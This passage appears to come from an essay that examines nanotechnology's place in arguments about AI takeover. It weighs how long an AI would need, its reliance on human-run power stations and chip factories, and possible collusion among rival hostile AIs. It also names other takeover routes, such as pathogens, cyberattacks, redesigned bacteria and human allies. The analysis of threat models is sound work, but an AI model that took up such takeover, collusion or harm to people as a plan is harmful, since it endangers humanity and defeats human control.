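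An AI that needs years would also lose its lead. In *Total Nano Domination*, half-finished machines and shared results kept rival countries from getting far ahead of one another, and the same could happen with rival AIs. Weaker systems would meanwhile have time to change the world, including its defences, before any of them could build nanomachines. This helps people only if the rivals don't cooperate against them. In the comments on his post, Yudkowsky suggested that several hostile AIs might compromise and act together.

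During those years, the AI would also depend on people to run the power stations and chip factories that keep it working. If it killed them before it could replace them, it would soon fail too. Nanotechnology is convenient for the takeover story because one invention supplies both the weapon and the replacement for the human economy.

Much of the argument for AI takeover holds even though nanotechnology has developed slowly. The missed dates are not evidence about whether a superintelligence would have goals that conflict with human ones, or whether people could control it. Yudkowsky and Soares have also broadened the technology they consider to include machines that might count as biotechnology, nanotechnology or something in between. An AI that redesigned bacteria would not need to wait for mechanosynthesis, and assembler forecasts are of little use in estimating how long the redesign would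 take.

Some people who worry about AI would prefer to leave assemblers out of the argument. *For FAI*, a post on LessWrong, complained that arguments about AI used molecular nanotechnology with "all the physics swept under the rug", and doubted that this was the best way to present the case. An AI could attempt a takeover by other means, such as engineered pathogens or cyberattacks, and forty years of assembler forecasts are no evidence against those. But neither would let the AI do without people afterwards, so it would also need robots or human allies to keep its computers running.
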